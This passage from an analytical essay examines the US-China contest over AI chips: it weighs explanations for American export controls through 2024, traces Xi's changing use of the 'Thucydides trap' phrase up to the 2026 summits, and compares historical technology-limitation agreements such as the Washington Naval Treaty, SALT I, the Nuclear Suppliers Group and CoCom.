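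Ding thinks the United States is better placed to spread AI because it has more software engineers throughout its economy and more companies that use AI tools. Revenue is a crude measure of adoption, but it also suggests an American lead. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The comparison probably understates Chinese use, since many Chinese models are free to download. Ding therefore thinks American policymakers worry too much about leaks to China and too little about training engineers and admitting Chinese students.

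### What would each side give up?

If the two governments agreed to cap each country's leading chip designer at 10 million H100-equivalents a year, Nvidia would lose more than half of its 2026 output. Huawei would not reach the cap until about 2030, and only in the optimistic scenario. If leading sectors decide which country leads, Washington would be giving up its main advantage for very little.

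A cap that fixed the present ratio between the two countries would look much worse for China, but if the gap is going to widen until 2028 or later, it would leave China closer to the United States than open competition would. But Chinese leaders may believe Huawei's plans more than Epoch AI's forecasts, and they would not want to be held to 14 percent in the 2030s.

On Ding's account, both countries would give up little by capping the largest training runs, because most of the gains would come from using existing models more widely. They would give up far more by capping total compute, since that would limit such use too. The United States would have more to lose than China from a cap on total compute if Ding is right that Americans are better at spreading the technology. His theory also implies that power would shift slowly, and in bargaining models rivals can settle a slow shift much more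 easily than a sudden one.

A decision to sell chips to China could change the balance quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. China has the electricity and is building the data centres to use them. An American concession on access could therefore be very valuable to Beijing but hard for Washington to reverse once the chips had arrived.

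Wei and Solingen raise a possibility that would reconcile the two theories. They ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that its own replication drives its spread. If so, AI would depend much less on the slow training of engineers, and a short lead in chips could become a large economic lead within a few years. Both governments would then give up a great deal by accepting almost any hardware limit.

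In AI hardware the established power is pulling ahead, so China has at least as much reason as the United States to ask whether the other side would still honour a limit in 2028. This reverses the usual commitment problem, in which the established power worries that the rising one will break an agreement once it is stronger.

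## How have the theories been applied to the contest over chips?

Scholars have used power-transition theory mainly to explain why the United States restricted chip exports to China. Politicians and commentators have used the Thucydides trap more loosely, to describe the whole relationship. The export controls test both theories better than speeches do, because a government has to give something up to restrict exports.

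### American chip controls from 2018 to 2024

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and halted its main operations within a month. Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump to look into the case. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and replace its board.

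Huawei got no such reprieve. In May 2019 the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive American goods without a licence. TSMC could still make the chips that Huawei designed, so in 2020 Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to cover them. It added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

These measures named particular companies, whereas the rules of 7 October 2022 applied to every buyer in China. They restricted sales of powerful AI chips and of equipment for advanced chip factories, and limited the help Americans could give those factories. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of its connection to other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the A800 for Chinese customers, with the processing power of its restricted A100 but a slower connection. A year later the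 department dropped the connection threshold, which brought the A800 under the controls. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

Joe Biden's officials called their approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. In *U.S. Export Control Policies on China's Semiconductor Industry*, Chen (2025) finds that under Biden the controls spread from technology to investment and skilled workers.

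### What did officials say the controls were for?

The Commerce Department gave a military reason for the October 2022 rules, saying that the Chinese armed forces used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, as Kot (2025) recounts in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*. Commerce secretary Gina Raimondo said in November 2022 that the United States was not seeking to decouple from China. Treasury secretary Janet Yellen said in April 2023 that the controls were not meant to stifle China's modernisation.

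Many observers didn't believe this. Kot quotes one analyst who thought the rules were designed to "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer". An industry expert told the *New York Times* that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war.

In a speech in September 2022, three weeks before the rules were issued, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said it now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones such as advanced logic and memory chips.

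These two aims call for different rules. Suppose each generation of chips is three times as fast as the last. A rule that keeps China two generations behind always lets it buy chips a ninth as fast as the best. A rule that fixes the permitted speed at today's best lets it buy chips a ninth as fast as the best after two generations, a twenty-seventh after three, and a smaller fraction with each later generation. The October 2022 rules set a fixed limit on processing power, and the department did not raise it in 2023 as chips got faster. A fixed limit fits Sullivan's aim better than the older policy.

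Sullivan's speech deserves more weight than Raimondo's or Yellen's statements, because the two of them spoke after the rules came out, when they had reason to reassure Beijing and American exporters. But his speech does not prove that the aim was to hold back China's economy, since a government might want the largest possible lead for purely military reasons.

### The controls as preventive action

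Chen interprets the controls as an established power's attempt to delay a power transition, and says that power-transition theory predicts such preventive action. Organski's original version of the theory probably does not, because in it the challenger starts the war and outsiders can do little to stop the challenger's growth. The reasoning Chen describes is closer to the commitment problem.

Chen also finds that American pressure made China much less satisfied with the status quo, which led it to replace foreign chips with its own more quickly. However, a shift to domestic chips is weak evidence of dissatisfaction with the international order, because even a country content with the rest of the order would look for new suppliers if its old one became unreliable.

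*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, describes a move from containing China's rise to imposing steep costs on China. It models the dispute as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first, anticipating the other's response. Washington chooses how strict to make its controls, and Beijing then chooses between costly responses. The article also explains that allies complicate the choice, because the United States needs enough influence over them to secure their cooperation but may draw overly dependent allies into policies that harm them.

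A game with this order of moves fits 2022 better than 2025, when China's restrictions on rare earths meant that Washington also faced hard choices.

### Other explanations

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks of trade and finance often run through a few hubs, and that a government with authority over a hub can spy on its rivals or cut them off. This explains how Washington was able to restrict Chinese access to chips and why it chose chips over goods that China could buy from anyone, but it explains much less about why Washington wanted to restrict China's access in the first place.

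Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory holds that governments respond to threats and not to power alone. How threatening a state appears depends on its total power, its nearness, its offensive capabilities and how aggressive its intentions seem. Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira (2024), in *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior*, apply the theory to bans and export controls from 2017 to 2023. They set nearness aside because a cyberattack can come from anywhere. They judge China's offensive capabilities by how far it has merged civilian and military industry, and its intentions by its cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation. They find that Western states have responded with "gradual balancing", which can begin with diplomatic coordination and extend to export controls and closer alignment against China.

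Kot gives a more specific reason for the breadth of the controls. Since the 1990s the United States had generally approved exports for civilian use and refused those that would significantly strengthen the Chinese armed forces. This policy works only if officials can tell civilian buyers from military ones. Kot argues that this became much harder as Chinese companies came under closer state direction and Xi integrated civilian and military industry. Washington moved towards restricting the whole country because it could not trust buyers' descriptions of themselves.

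Dale Copeland's theory of trade expectations (*Economic Interdependence and War*, 2015) is more useful for explaining China's reaction. Copeland argues that a country that depends on imports has good reason to stay at peace while it expects those imports to continue, and becomes more likely to fight if it expects to lose them. The warning that Washington might cut off more in future may therefore have mattered more to Beijing than the chips it lost in 2022. But China had already launched Made in China 2025, a programme to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, in 2015. If Copeland is right, a credible long-term licence for modest chips might do more to calm Beijing than one large shipment of better ones.

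Setting Copeland aside, the explanations differ in what they predict about American policy.

| Explanation | Controls should tighten when | They should cover | They should ease when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive action | China seems likely to gain power quickly | Whatever drives future power, including civilian uses | The expected shift in power shrinks |
| Weaponised interdependence | Washington discovers a chokepoint | Goods that China cannot replace | China finds substitutes |
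| Balance of threat | China arms or acts aggressively | Goods that add to military strength | China changes its conduct |
| Buyers that officials cannot tell apart | Civilian and military industry merge | All buyers in China | Washington can check who uses the goods |
| Domestic politics | Toughness on China wins support at home | Goods whose exporters have little influence | Exporters or voters bear heavy costs |

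### Which explanation fits best?

The timing of the controls counts against the broadest version of the preventive reading. The strictest controls were imposed between 2020 and 2025, when China's output fell relative to America's at market exchange rates. If officials had been reacting to parity in total output, they would have had less reason to tighten controls in those years.

The argument is stronger when narrowed to the shift in power that AI computing might bring. The US export rules of October 2022 came out seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside the industry paid much attention to large AI models. Officials were acting on a forecast that computing power would matter a great deal. In bargaining theory, large, fast shifts of this kind are the dangerous ones, whether or not they involve national output.

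Kot's explanation also fits the dates. In 2020 the Commerce Department ended a licence exception for civilian buyers in China and several other countries, saying that those countries were integrating civilian and military technology. The country-wide rules on chips followed two years later. Weaponised interdependence explains the dates less well, because American companies had dominated chip design for decades before 2018. However, ZTE's near-collapse may have shown officials how powerful a weapon that dominance was.

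The choice of goods to control is harder to interpret. Bradford and colleagues point out that consumer electronics now use more advanced chips than weapons do. The latest iPhone might contain 3-nanometre chips, while America's latest stealth fighter has systems that run on 90-nanometre chips from about 20 years ago. Controls meant to deprive Chinese missiles and aircraft of parts would therefore have to cover old chips. The October 2022 rules covered the newest chips, which are useful for designing weapons, analysing intelligence and training AI models, but also for much ordinary business. That is consistent with prevention, but also with a military aim if the American government could not tell military buyers in China from civilian ones.

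In *Why China Weaponized the Thucydides Trap*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Smith and Zhang (2026) observe that the United States also uses sanctions and export controls against Iran, Russia, North Korea and Cuba, none of which is about to overtake it. They note that India now exceeds China in population and growth rate but arouses far less fear. They conclude that a country's conduct and type of government often matter at least as much as its power.

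Japan in the 1980s is a better comparison than India, whose economy is less than a fifth the size of America's and which nobody expects to reach parity soon. Japan was a democratic ally, but Washington still put heavy pressure on its chipmakers when they overtook American firms. Washington wanted a larger share of the Japanese market and an end to sales below cost, and it didn't try to deprive Japan of technology. This suggests that economic overtaking is enough to cause friction, but that a country tries to deny another technology only when it also sees that country as a threat.

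Two American allies, Japan and the Netherlands, adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, although China was not about to take a leading position from either. Their decisions may reflect fear of China, as balance-of-threat theory would predict, but both had also come under American pressure. Papageorgiou and her colleagues count following American recommendations as a form of balancing, so their method cannot separate a government's own fear of China from its wish to please Washington. They present their study as a plausibility probe, a preliminary check before a proper test.

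Washington's willingness to trade some restrictions away is the best evidence that prevention does not fully explain them. It let ZTE recover in 2018, and in 2025 it lifted restrictions on chip-design software in return for rare earths. A government determined to hold China back would not have done either unless it had to. Both cases look more like Washington using a chokepoint for leverage, though China's own leverage did much to bring about the second.

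The best explanation for the October 2022 controls is therefore that the United States feared a fast shift in power through AI and could not tell Chinese buyers apart. The earlier measures against companies owed more to law enforcement, suspicion of Huawei and the trade dispute. Neither explanation requires China to be near parity with the United States.

Each explanation points to a different concession in a deal. If Washington mainly fears losing its lead, China can offer little except to stay behind. If Washington mainly fears Chinese conduct, changing that conduct could help. If the problem is that officials cannot tell whether a chip buyer is a hospital or a weapons laboratory, a reliable way to monitor where chips go would remove much of the reason for a country-wide ban.

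### Forces inside each country

Explanations based on power and threat treat each government as a single decision-maker. Bradford and colleagues accept that power and threat matter but argue that constitutions, laws and relations between business and the state determine how a government responds. They expect the United States to keep preferring export controls that the executive can impose alone, and China to keep relying on state-led investment. They think the European Union will keep relying mainly on national measures while it tries to build a common policy.

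The events of 2022 illustrate the American preference. The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised chip factories, had to pass both houses of Congress, whereas the Commerce Department could impose the October export controls by regulation. The regulation took full effect within two weeks, and the department invited public comments afterwards. A president who wants to look tough on China can therefore do so much faster by imposing export controls than by subsidising factories.

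Bradford and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the outcome. They say domestic political and commercial pressures limit escalation, because companies lose sales and consumers may pay more. Nvidia's A800 is an example of such pressure, since the company had a strong incentive to look for whatever the rules still allowed. But in that case, the pressure led to a stricter rule a year later.

A president can offer relief quickly, without asking Congress, but the same president or the next one can also take it away. China therefore has reason to discount any promise that rests on a regulation alone.

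### From denial to embrace in Beijing

Xi used to reject the Thucydides trap. In Seattle in September 2015 he said there was "no such thing", but that major countries might create such traps for themselves if they repeatedly misjudged each other's intentions (China Daily, 2015). Two days later Barack Obama said he did not believe in the trap either, and that the United States welcomed the rise of a peaceful China (Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, 2015). Li Zhihui, a writer for the state news agency Xinhua, compared applying the idea to the two countries with practising medicine from the writings of an ancient Greek physician.

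The Chinese government held this position for years. As late as 2022 a spokesman said that China had never believed in the trap, according to Smith and Zhang. By October 2023 Xi was no longer denying that the danger existed. He told visiting American senators that the trap was "not inevitable" and that the planet was big enough for both countries, according to Harvard Kennedy School, where Allison teaches.

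In Beijing on 14 May 2026, Xi asked whether China and the United States could overcome the Thucydides trap and create "a new paradigm of major-country relations". According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he called this "constructive strategic stability", with cooperation as the mainstay, competition within limits, manageable differences and a lasting peace. He also told the Americans to take extra care over Taiwan and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict.

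At the White House during the September summit, Xi answered the question by saying that the "Thucydides Trap can be overcome", according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). He accepted that the two countries would compete, but said the competition should be a race and not a wrestling match. In the talks that followed, he said they should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", Xinhua reports in *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026).

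The comparison with a race can be applied to chips. Runners may try as hard as they like but may not hold each other back, so China's efforts to catch up would be fair competition and American export controls would be a foul.

Chinese commentary suggests one reason for the change. A government has less reason to object to a theory that calls it the rising power if it expects and likes that title. *Does Pete Hegseth's volte-face on China reflect an America in decline?*, an essay on the website of a research centre at Tsinghua University, argues that the narrowing gap in power has given Beijing more ways to retaliate against American arms sales to Taiwan. In *A Tale of Thucydides*, Paul Krugman mentions a triumphant report from a nationalistic think tank linked to Renmin University and says belief in American decline has grown stronger in China during Trump's second term.

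Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, treats much of China's rise as complete. In Wang's view, the harder problem now is whether each country can accommodate the other's ambitions, and China has no intention of giving up its pursuit of technological strength. Wang welcomes the warm words but thinks they will not last without institutions to support them.

These views matter for a deal on chips, whether or not they are accurate. A government that expects to be stronger in ten years will want short agreements that it can renegotiate later. In AI hardware, where the American lead is probably growing, that preference could be a mistake.

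### Who is supposed to change?

Trump took the phrase in May as a remark about American decline. According to Good Morning America, he wrote on his social network that Xi had "very elegantly" called the United States a declining nation but had meant the Biden years. The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention American decline in its account, though the theory requires one power to be losing ground to another.

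At the September summit, Trump instead talked about common interests and the American pilots who fought for China in the Second World War (Garekar, 2026, *Trump, Xi urge pursuit of common ground as they meet*). Michael McFaul, a former ambassador to Russia, thought it odd that a president would let Xi's remark about the trap go unanswered in the White House, according to Hilden in *Trump labeled 'weird' as Xi delivers blunt warning right to his face*.

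Smith and Zhang's more serious complaint is that the phrase shifts responsibility for keeping the peace onto Washington, because it presents China's rise as natural and American fear as the problem. They quote a claim in *Global Times*, a nationalist Chinese newspaper, that trouble starts when the incumbent is afraid of its challenger. They ask what follows if the incumbent has good reason to be afraid, and list military coercion, espionage, the theft of intellectual property and the use of critical minerals as a weapon.

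In *The Folly of the Thucydides Trap*, Yu goes further, saying the theory excuses Chinese aggression as the normal behaviour of a rising power. He directs the China Center at the Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank. He traces Xi's interest in the theory to the Marxist belief that capitalism is bound to collapse.

Some of Yu's arguments are unconvincing. He describes the theory as a claim that war is inevitable, which Allison denies. He also objects that the established power, Sparta, won its war with Athens, but Allison's thesis is about whether such rivals fight, not who wins. And a belief in inevitable victory doesn't obviously make a country aggressive. If Chinese leaders were sure that China was bound to become the leading power, they would have a strong reason to wait.

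The complaint about responsibility is better supported. In his September speech, Xi asked for fair treatment of Chinese companies in the United States. He offered an open door to American firms, help with counternarcotics, regular talks between the two armed forces and invitations for 100,000 young Americans, but he did not offer to limit anything that China builds or sells. Washington would have to make most of the adjustment that the phrase implies, including less "guarding" in AI.

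The idea of a Thucydides trap could still be true even though it serves Beijing's interests to use it. Allison thought both sides would have to adjust. An American negotiator could accept that the danger is real and ask what China would give up to reduce it.

### Does the analogy fit a bargain over chips?

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the Thucydides trap doesn't fit the rivalry between the United States and China. The analogy comes from a military confrontation between territorial powers, whereas the United States and China compete over trade, chip controls, rare earths and technical standards. Trump and Xi spend much of their time haggling over tariffs, chips and purchases. In the commentary's view, a slow breakdown of institutions and common standards is a more plausible danger than a war that neither side wants.

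This is right about what the two governments mostly do, but it overstates the contrast with ancient Greece, since Athens and Sparta also bargained over a trade restriction, the ban on merchants from Megara. The analogy doesn't explain when such bargaining succeeds.

The commentary also points out that the analogy leaves out every country except the two main rivals. This is a serious omission for chips, because an agreement would restrict Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese companies, and a negotiator who thought only of Athens and Sparta would overlook their governments.

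The Lowy commentary mainly warns that if leaders in each country read every move by the other as a symptom of an unstoppable rivalry, they may dismiss the small, enforceable bargains that could keep the relationship manageable. They would then see a licence for a few thousand chips as a step towards defeat, or a delay in shipping rare earths as the start of a prolonged cutoff.

### Does belief in the trap make restraint likelier?

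How belief in the Thucydides trap affects agreement over chips depends on whether a leader thinks war is likely or unavoidable, and on what kind of restraint is on offer. Suppose a chip sale would earn the United States $2 billion but cause it $20 billion of harm if the two countries later went to war. The sale is worth making only if the chance of war is below 10 percent. An official who accepted Allison's 2015 judgement that war was more likely than not would refuse the sale even if it earned $10 billion. Belief in the trap therefore makes exchanges of access harder.

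It could make a mutual cap more attractive, since that would limit the damage each side could do in a war. But the side that is ahead would have to give up an advantage just when it expected to need it. Incident channels are easier to justify, because they require governments to give up almost nothing and are most valuable to those that consider war likely but avoidable. Xi's September speech followed this pattern. He said the trap could be overcome, and in the same passage he asked for regular military dialogue and better crisis communication, which a leader who thought war was certain would see no point in.

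Yu shares Steve Chan's worry that belief in the theory could help cause a war. The fear is reasonable, but recent history offers little sign that the phrase "Thucydides trap" has changed policy much. Leaders seem more often to have chosen their words to suit their policies. The United States imposed its main chip controls between 2018 and 2022, while Beijing was still denying that the trap existed. Xi brought it up with Trump at two summits in 2026, during a truce that owed much to China's control of rare earths.

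## Have rivals limited a strategic technology or its supply before?

Governments have tried to limit battleships, missiles, nuclear exports and even chips by agreement. Six well-known cases show what persuaded them to accept limits and what later undid those limits. Four of the six produced an agreement between the two main parties, but this is not a success rate, because people remember the cases that mattered and proposals that led nowhere leave few records. The count also depends on definitions, as Allison's does. The Soviet Union rejected an American missile freeze in 1964 and signed one in 1972, which could count as one success or as a failure followed by a success.

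### Battleships before and after the First World War

In the years before 1914, Germany was the rising naval power and Britain the established one. In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss limiting German naval shipbuilding. Röhl (2014), in *Doomed to failure*, writes that Kaiser Wilhelm took Britain's readiness to talk as confirmation that London had moved towards Germany's position. If he believed the fleet was already having the effect he wanted, he had little reason to stop building it.

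Germany was about to order three battleships beyond its existing programme. It offered to start them in 1913, 1916 and 1919 instead of 1912, 1914 and 1916, but wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral if Germany fought a war in Europe. The British cabinet would only promise not to make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany, and the German chancellor rejected this in March.

Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, thought Germany should refuse to negotiate until its fleet was complete. Naval strategists then commonly believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent's had an even chance in battle. A limit signed too early would have stopped Germany just short of that ratio.

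The naval talks between Britain and Germany collapsed before anyone had to settle how to check compliance. Difficulty observing shipbuilding was not the obstacle, since battleships took years to build in well-known yards and Germany published its naval laws. Britain then set out to build more battleships than Germany, however many Germany built. According to Mental Floss, this eventually persuaded Tirpitz to take a softer line before a Reichstag committee in February 1913. He accepted a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones, but the two governments never made it a treaty.

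Germany's demand for a political promise is the part most relevant to chips. Beijing could likewise ask for a promise that Washington would not give in return for a technical limit, most obviously one about Taiwan. The two situations otherwise differ a lot. Britain could not stop German shipyards by withholding a component, and battleships had no commercial use.

Ten years later the United States, Britain and Japan did agree on a ratio. Japan was then the rising power in the Pacific. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (text held by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO, 1924). The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could have 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

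Japan had wanted seven tons for every ten American tons. American codebreakers had learned the lowest ratio it would accept, and the U.S. Army notes that this put Washington in a powerful position. Six tons for every ten was still a reasonable result for Japan. According to *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan began the talks with 55 percent of the Americans' capital ships and only 18 percent of their GDP. The treaty therefore gave it a slightly better ratio than it already had, and a far better one than it could have maintained in an arms race.

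The head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a naval limit would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. In return, the United States also gave up its right to fortify Guam, according to Weapons and Warfare, so any American fleet in the western Pacific would have to fight thousands of miles from a strong base.

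The treaty had no inspectors. Governments told each other when they laid down and completed capital ships, and naval attachés kept watch. The limits on capital ships largely held, but navies shifted their competition to what the treaty left out. They built heavy cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit, and aircraft carriers below 10,000 tons did not count towards any total. A second treaty in 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, barred the parties from starting new capital ships until the end of 1936.

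Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and it left at the end of 1936. The treaty's opponents in the Japanese navy had argued since 1921 that the United States could build almost any number of warships, so Japan had to prepare as thoroughly as possible for war. Katō Tomosaburō had agreed about American capacity but concluded that Japan therefore needed a limit. By the mid-1930s, the successors to the treaty's opponents were the stronger faction in Tokyo.

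Costlow (2022) sees striking parallels between 1922 and 2022, including a growing revisionist power in Asia. China is behind in AI hardware, as Japan was in naval power, and would probably fall further behind in an open race. But the gap is much larger now. The treaty raised Japan from 55 percent of the American fleet to 60. The same proportional gain would raise China from 14 percent of American AI compute to about 15, and it is hard to imagine Beijing signing that. It is also hard to imagine Washington accepting the treaty's 5:3 ratio, which would let China more than quadruple its share. The American government also wanted to save money in 1922, whereas American companies are now competing to buy chips.

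### Missiles in 1972

The Soviet Union was the rising nuclear power of the 1960s. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* reports that in January 1964 it rejected an American proposal to freeze the number of missiles and bombers because the United States was ahead. By the time the two countries began the SALT talks in November 1969, the Soviet Union was catching up fast. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that the Soviet force of land-based intercontinental missiles grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, while the American force had stayed at 1,054 since 1967. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, judges that the Soviet Union had reached parity with the United States by May 1972.

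Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors for shooting down missiles, and later to 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The Interim Agreement banned building new missile silos after 1 July 1972 and capped submarine-launched missiles at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

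The United States thus accepted fewer missiles than the Soviet Union. In 1972 it had 1,710 land and submarine missiles, about 76 percent of the Soviet total of roughly 2,240. It could accept this because it led in warheads and bombers. A freeze also suited it, since only the Soviet Union was still adding missiles. Parity in 1972 meant judging very different forces to be roughly equal, and many Americans disliked that judgement. Congress urged Nixon to seek a later treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits.

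Neither country would admit inspectors, so each counted the other's silos by satellite. Both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal weapons from them. The Interim Agreement expired after five years, in October 1977, but both governments had already announced that they would keep honouring it while they negotiated a successor. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build new missile defences. By then Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been.

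Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. According to *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, the United States developed missiles with several independently aimed warheads five years before the Soviet Union, and the negotiators did not restrict these missiles. A Minuteman III carried three warheads, so the number of warheads could grow while the number of silos stayed the same.

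A cap on the number of chips would have the same weakness, because Nvidia's chips are so much faster than Huawei's that a cap would have to count performance. Large data centres are at least as visible from space as silos, but a stockpile of chips is not. More fundamentally, American leaders had come to think that more missiles would add little to their security, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing thinks it has enough compute.

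### Keeping nuclear technology from others

The two superpowers also cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs, and committed all other members not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects those other members' nuclear plants. The superpowers accepted no limit on their own arsenals and promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

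Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this cooperation with a game-theoretic model. The superpowers can coerce holdouts only if there are few of them, so most countries must comply voluntarily. The superpowers also have to work together, to share the burden and to keep either from exploiting the other's efforts. In this account, Washington and Moscow came to favour cooperation because France and China had become much more troublesome allies once they had the bomb. In Maddux and Macdonald's 2017 roundtable (*Article Review Forum 68*), the historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees, giving more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear West Germany and to strategic parity, which left both superpowers vulnerable and keen to stabilise Europe.

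The disagreement matters for AI because, if the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated over trouble with new owners of the technology, Washington and Beijing could work together against third parties whatever the balance between them. If the earlier rivals cooperated because each was vulnerable to the other, Washington and Beijing may not do so until each can seriously hurt the other with AI. The dates do not settle the question, because the treaty came after the Soviet Union could destroy American cities but before it matched American missile numbers.

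The NPT did not stop companies from selling equipment that could help a country make bomb material. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian reactor and heavy water from the United States. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how Kissinger, then secretary of state, brought together seven suppliers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and West Germany. Within about two months, the Soviet Union had agreed to attend. France took much longer because it had refused to sign the NPT and feared looking like a member of a cartel. Kissinger persuaded France by promising that the group would decide by consensus and leave existing contracts alone.

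In 1975, two White House aides told Kissinger in *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council* that seven nuclear supplier countries broadly agreed on four conditions for exports. A buyer had to promise not to make a nuclear explosive, accept IAEA inspection, guard the goods properly and impose the same conditions on anyone it passed them on to. These conditions would suit AI chips quite well if the forbidden use were changed.

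The group adopted guidelines that autumn, which each government applied voluntarily. It stopped meeting in 1978 after its members failed to agree on stricter inspections, and resumed only when the Gulf War revealed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme. By 2023 it had 48 participating governments, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). The original guidelines left out dual-use equipment, such as the electrical inverters that A.Q. Khan's Pakistani network tried to buy for its centrifuges in the late 1970s. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although more than 30 have explored the option.

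Rivals would find chips harder to withhold jointly than nuclear technology. Countries rarely buy a reactor or an enrichment plant, whereas Nvidia alone makes millions of chips a year. The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter in 1974, so it gave up few sales by joining. China, by contrast, hopes to sell AI chips abroad, although Huawei has none to spare now.

Washington meanwhile kept its embargo on advanced technology exports to the Soviet Union. Two rivals can therefore deny something to others while still denying things to each other.

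### A chip agreement between allies

In 1986 the United States made a chip agreement with Japan, an ally that was also a rising economic competitor. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, reports that Japan's share of the market for DRAM memory chips rose from under 30 percent in 1978 to about 75 percent in 1986, while the American share fell from 70 to 20 percent. American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling below fair value, and of keeping foreign chips out of Japan.

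Japan agreed to monitor the costs and prices of the chips its companies exported to the United States, according to the text in The Wire China's *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (2024). The US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each company every quarter. In a secret letter, Japan also recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. With that wording, the US government could treat the figure as a promise while the Japanese government treated it as a forecast.

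Japan's trade ministry did not control the chipmakers, and many were slow to obey it. In March 1987 Ronald Reagan announced tariffs of 100 percent on $300 million of Japanese imports. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) calls this the first and largest such retaliation against Japan since the war. Some reports suggested that the ministry was secretly pleased, because the tariffs showed the companies that they had to follow its directives.

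The price rules raised costs for American computer makers, while Japanese exporters reportedly made $1.2 billion in 1988 on one type of memory chip alone. The computer makers organised against the rules, and Washington and Tokyo dropped them when they renewed the agreement in 1991. An international trade panel had already ruled against Japan's monitoring of prices in other countries. In the Senate Finance Committee's *S. Hrg. 102-155* (1991), Senator Max Baucus said the agreement had stopped dumping but remained far short of the 20 percent target. The foreign share reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992, then slipped just below 20. The agreement expired in 1996.

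High prices also attracted South Korean companies, which the agreement did not cover. South Korean firms now dominate high-bandwidth memory, though for many other reasons as well. A deal between Washington and Beijing could similarly benefit chipmakers in countries that did not sign it.

This is the closest precedent in subject matter, but the United States wanted to sell Japan more chips, whereas it now refuses to sell China its best chips. Japan also relied on the United States for its defence and gave way partly to avoid trade penalties. China has no such reason to give way, and in 2025 it showed that it could retaliate.

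### Denial without an agreement

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, is an example of an established power and its allies restricting a rival's access to technology without the rival's consent. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of technology they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom was never a treaty, and each member government enforced the lists on its own companies.

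In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (*Texas National Security Review*), Lind and Mastanduno (2025) draw three lessons from it. Controls tend to spread to more and more goods, which weakens enforcement and encourages suppliers to defect. The target finds ways around the controls, and allies quarrel over them.

The Soviet Union had about a thousand KGB agents stealing foreign technology by the early 1980s. CoCom's members granted thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. The Japanese firm Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers to the Soviet navy's suppliers. Toshiba did so after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. In the early 1980s Washington applied its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told them to fulfil their contracts.

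It is unclear how much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that the lead in microelectronics was 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and 4 to 6 years a decade later. With estimates of the lead this far apart, nobody could have measured CoCom's share of it precisely.

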